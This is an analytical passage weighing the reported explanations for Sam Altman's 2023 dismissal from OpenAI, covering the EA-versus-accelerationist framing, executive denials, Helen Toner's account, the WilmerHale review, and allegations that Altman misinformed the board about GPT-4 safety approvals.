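Other reports suggested specific triggers. Kara Swisher and Alex Heath of The Verge pointed to OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where Altman had announced customised versions of ChatGPT. Protos' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman fired and hired in one weekend* mentioned a rumour about "Tigris", Altman's plan for a chip to rival Nvidia's, which had interested Middle Eastern investors. Reports on 22 November said that Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning, had alarmed some staff.

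All of these accounts relied on unnamed sources. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, so none of these events is likely to have been the original cause. Toner later rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors.

### Effective altruists against accelerationists

Commentators turned the reported dispute into a contest between two movements, effective altruism and effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". Many supporters of effective altruism think advanced AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, and they want AI companies to be cautious. Supporters of effective accelerationism, which began online in about 2022, believe that unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI, will solve problems such as poverty and war. They generally consider the risk of extinction negligible, oppose regulation and call their opponents "doomers".

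Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday after the dismissal. Andreessen also reposted a thread in which another founder called the dismissal a "ridiculous stunt" by doomers. An account named "Beff Jezos — e/acc" replied, advising companies to keep effective altruists off their boards. David Sacks, another investor, wanted founders and investors to replace the directors, and wanted the non-profit to become an ordinary corporation. These posts are good evidence of what accelerationists thought of the board, but their writers were not present when it made its decision.

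Lichtenberg acknowledged that nobody outside knew exactly why the board had acted, but wrote that "multiple reports" pointed to worries about AI's dangers. He argued that OpenAI's structure had contained this tension from the start. OpenAI's chief operating officer had told staff on Saturday that safety practices were not the cause, but Lichtenberg's article, published on Sunday afternoon, did not mention this denial.

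On Monday Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the crisis with the collapse a year earlier of the company founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist later convicted of fraud. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* was more tentative than its title, suggesting that the real story "may be" the board's concerns about AI safety.

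There was little factual basis for all this. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, counted two of the four directors, Toner and McCauley, as associated with the movement. Two votes were not enough to remove Altman, and the two directors' associations don't show why they voted as they did. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* called both movements a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's usual impulses. On that view, describing the crisis as a battle of ideas may have made an ordinary dispute about power and trust sound grander than it was.

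Chowdhury had written about effective accelerationism before the crisis, in an article Business Insider published on 28 July 2023. The headline called the movement "Silicon Valley's favorite obscure theory about progress at all costs" and mentioned Andreessen's support. In November, Lichtenberg credited Business Insider with tracing the movement's ideas to the British philosopher Nick Land, but did not name a journalist. He probably meant Chowdhury's article, since its subject matches, though Business Insider may have published other explanations.

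Chowdhury wrote his article almost four months before the dismissal, so it can't show whether he later blamed the dismissal on a clash between these movements, or whether he stated that as fact, attributed it to someone or left it open. The phrase "progress at all costs" in the headline may not be his own, because editors often write headlines.

### The denials

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff on Saturday 18 November that he could "say definitively" that Altman's firing was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) includes the full text.

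Lightcap was not a director, and he wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise". His memo is second-hand evidence, based on "multiple conversations" that executives had held with the board since then. He was also trying to calm frightened staff, which was easier if he could say that nothing dangerous or illegal had happened.

His denial was also narrower than it may have sounded, because directors could have been satisfied with OpenAI's safety practices and still have thought that Altman was moving too fast. Shear's denial the next evening came closer to addressing this. According to Platformer, he wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". Protos quoted him as adding that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercialising our awesome models".

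Shear's statement deserves more weight than Lightcap's, because the directors had just chosen him and he had little reason to protect Altman. Still, he had accepted the job after only a few hours' thought, and by saying "specific" he did not rule out a more general worry.

Platformer judged that these statements together nearly exonerated Altman. This seems right as a description of their effect, because Lightcap and Shear had ruled out the most serious possible reasons for his firing, while the directors, who could have given examples of what they meant by a lack of candour, kept silent.

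### Toner's account

Toner gave her first long public account on a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024. Hetzner (2024) quoted her in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* as saying that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board". She said he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but all four directors eventually concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

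She said she could not share every example. Those she did give covered quite different matters:

- The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said.
- Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
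- He had "on multiple occasions" given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, a claim that BNN Bloomberg (2024) also reported.
- After she published the article that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he had lied to other directors to try to force her off the board.

She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and given the board screenshots.

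The dispute over Toner's article was more complicated than her account suggests. Sutskever had disliked the article too, so Altman hadn't simply made up the objection, though he may still have misrepresented other directors' views. Toner says the board was already seriously discussing dismissing Altman at the time, so the episode probably confirmed the directors' doubts rather than creating them.

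Toner had lost her seat over the dismissal and had an obvious reason to defend it. But her account matches the board's original wording, so she did not invent the complaint about candour afterwards. Bret Taylor, replying for OpenAI, noted that "over 95% of employees" had asked for Altman's return. That has no bearing on whether Altman misled the directors, since most employees could not have known what he had told them.

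### The WilmerHale review

By then OpenAI had already published its own explanation. Altman had accepted an investigation as a condition of his return, and a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it on 8 December 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI released a summary of their findings in March 2024.

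WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. According to the summary, the board did not dismiss him over product safety, "the pace of development", OpenAI's finances or what the company told investors and customers. This contradicts the safety-versus-commercialization explanation more directly than Lightcap's memo does, because it covers the speed of development as well as safety.

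The lawyers also found that the 17 November announcement had accurately described the board's decision and reasons. This supports the candour explanation as an account of the directors' motives, but it doesn't establish that Altman had deceived them. WilmerHale criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Taylor nevertheless said that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

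WilmerHale's best-known finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", is a fairly weak defence of him. A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion.

Toner and McCauley, two former directors, argued in an article that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman’s replacement", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Their reply addresses whether safety concerns made the dismissal necessary, while the published summary addresses whether they motivated it.

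Outsiders can't check any of this, which is the larger problem. OODA Loop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report which OpenAI did not publish. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that there was no written report, a finding Tech Brew summarised. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage thezvi quoted.

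Accounts also differ on what the lawyers investigated. According to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker article, the lawyers focused narrowly on possible criminality, while OpenAI's summary describes a wider review of management and governance. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another one necessary. Altman had helped choose Taylor and Summers, which adds to the doubts. The finding about motive therefore deserves some weight, but less than a published investigation would.

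### The safety approvals and Sutskever's memos

The most specific allegation linking Altman's candour to safety is about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee that reviewed the safety of new releases. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, according to the summary of Keach Hagey's book in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

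Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. McCauley learned of it when an employee stopped her as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach", according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quoted. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Hagey describes a test of GPT-4, while Farrow and Marantz describe the release of an early version of ChatGPT. All three agree that a required safety step was missing and that the board did not hear about it from Altman.

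These cases probably account for at least part of Toner's complaint about safety processes. Altman could have forgotten the Indian test or thought it was Microsoft's responsibility, but telling directors that a committee had approved three features when it had approved one is harder to excuse, unless he had wrong information himself.

Sutskever's memos covered much more than safety. He assembled about 70 pages of material for the independent directors, including messages from Slack, the company's internal chat service. Tech Brew reported that one memo opened with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", and that the first item was "Lying".

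Farrow and Marantz looked for a single decisive incident but found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase also quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, gave contradictory accounts of who should appear on a live stream and misled colleagues about safety requirements. Most of these incidents would look minor on their own, which may be one reason the directors struggled to explain his dismissal in November 2023.

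The two journalists also obtained more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020. Amodei wrote that Altman had denied that a clause in the 2019 agreement with Microsoft existed, even after Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei objected to the clause, which let Microsoft block mergers, because OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that came close to building safe artificial general intelligence first. He now runs a competitor, and his notes describe events years before the dismissal. But they contain the same kind of complaint as Sutskever's memos, and Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends.

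### Altman's replies

Altman has disputed some of these allegations and said he does not remember others. He said he did not benefit from the Startup Fund, which held $175 million. He told The New Yorker he did not remember the exchange with Amodei about the Microsoft clause. At the trial in May 2026, he defended himself as an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

On the call after his dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he repeatedly said, "This is just so fucked up," and added, "I can’t change my personality." thezvi notes that Altman does not recall the remark but does not deny it. The directors might have heard it as a confession, but it could equally have been exasperation from someone who had just lost his job and did not accept the charge.

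Farrow gave a more sympathetic reading in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Altman had spoken to him about being a people pleaser and having changed over time. Farrow thought Altman tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, but rejected the most extreme descriptions from Altman's critics. That tendency would explain contradictory job offers quite well, but it is less reassuring as an explanation of what Altman told a board whose duty was to oversee him.

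Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don’t match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". He said this more than two years after his dismissal, and his views may have changed in that time, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2023.

### Where the explanations overlap

The false information about GPT-4's approvals fits both the safety and candour explanations. It concerned safety, but the directors' complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them about it. If he had openly asked to release the two unapproved features, the board could have argued with him or refused, which it could not do without knowing that the review was incomplete.

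Most of the other allegations had little to do with safety. The Startup Fund allegation concerned money and disclosure, and the one about conflicting job offers concerned management. An unnamed board member told The New Yorker that the problem was "more about a practical inability to govern the company". The candour explanation accounts for all of this, while the safety-versus-commercialization explanation accounts for only part.

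Safety concerns do help explain why the directors took the problem so seriously. Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI" and, according to Marantz, did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button". The directors of an ordinary software company might have put up with a chief executive who told people what they wanted to hear, but directors who believed their company might build something capable of destroying humanity would have much more reason to insist on the truth.

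OpenAI also had a conflict over resources for safety. It had promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2%. Researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for products, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

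This is the best evidence for the safety-versus-commercialization explanation, especially since Sutskever led the team with Leike. But the people involved did not split neatly between the two sides. When Leike complained about the shortage, Murati told him to stop pressing because the promise had never been realistic. She also provided most of Sutskever's screenshots against Altman. Whatever her reasons, she does not fit the role of a safety advocate resisting commercial pressure.

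In May 2024, two months after OpenAI published WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development, TechCentral still gave the simpler explanation that Altman's removal had followed a clash with Sutskever over how quickly to develop products and how to limit their harms. Windows Central's *Nobel Prize winner claims former OpenAI chief scientist fired Sam Altman* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had taught Sutskever, later said he was proud that his former student had fired Altman, whom he considered much less concerned with safety than with profits. Hinton may be right about Altman's priorities, but he was not on the board, and the directors themselves have mostly talked about whether they could believe Altman.
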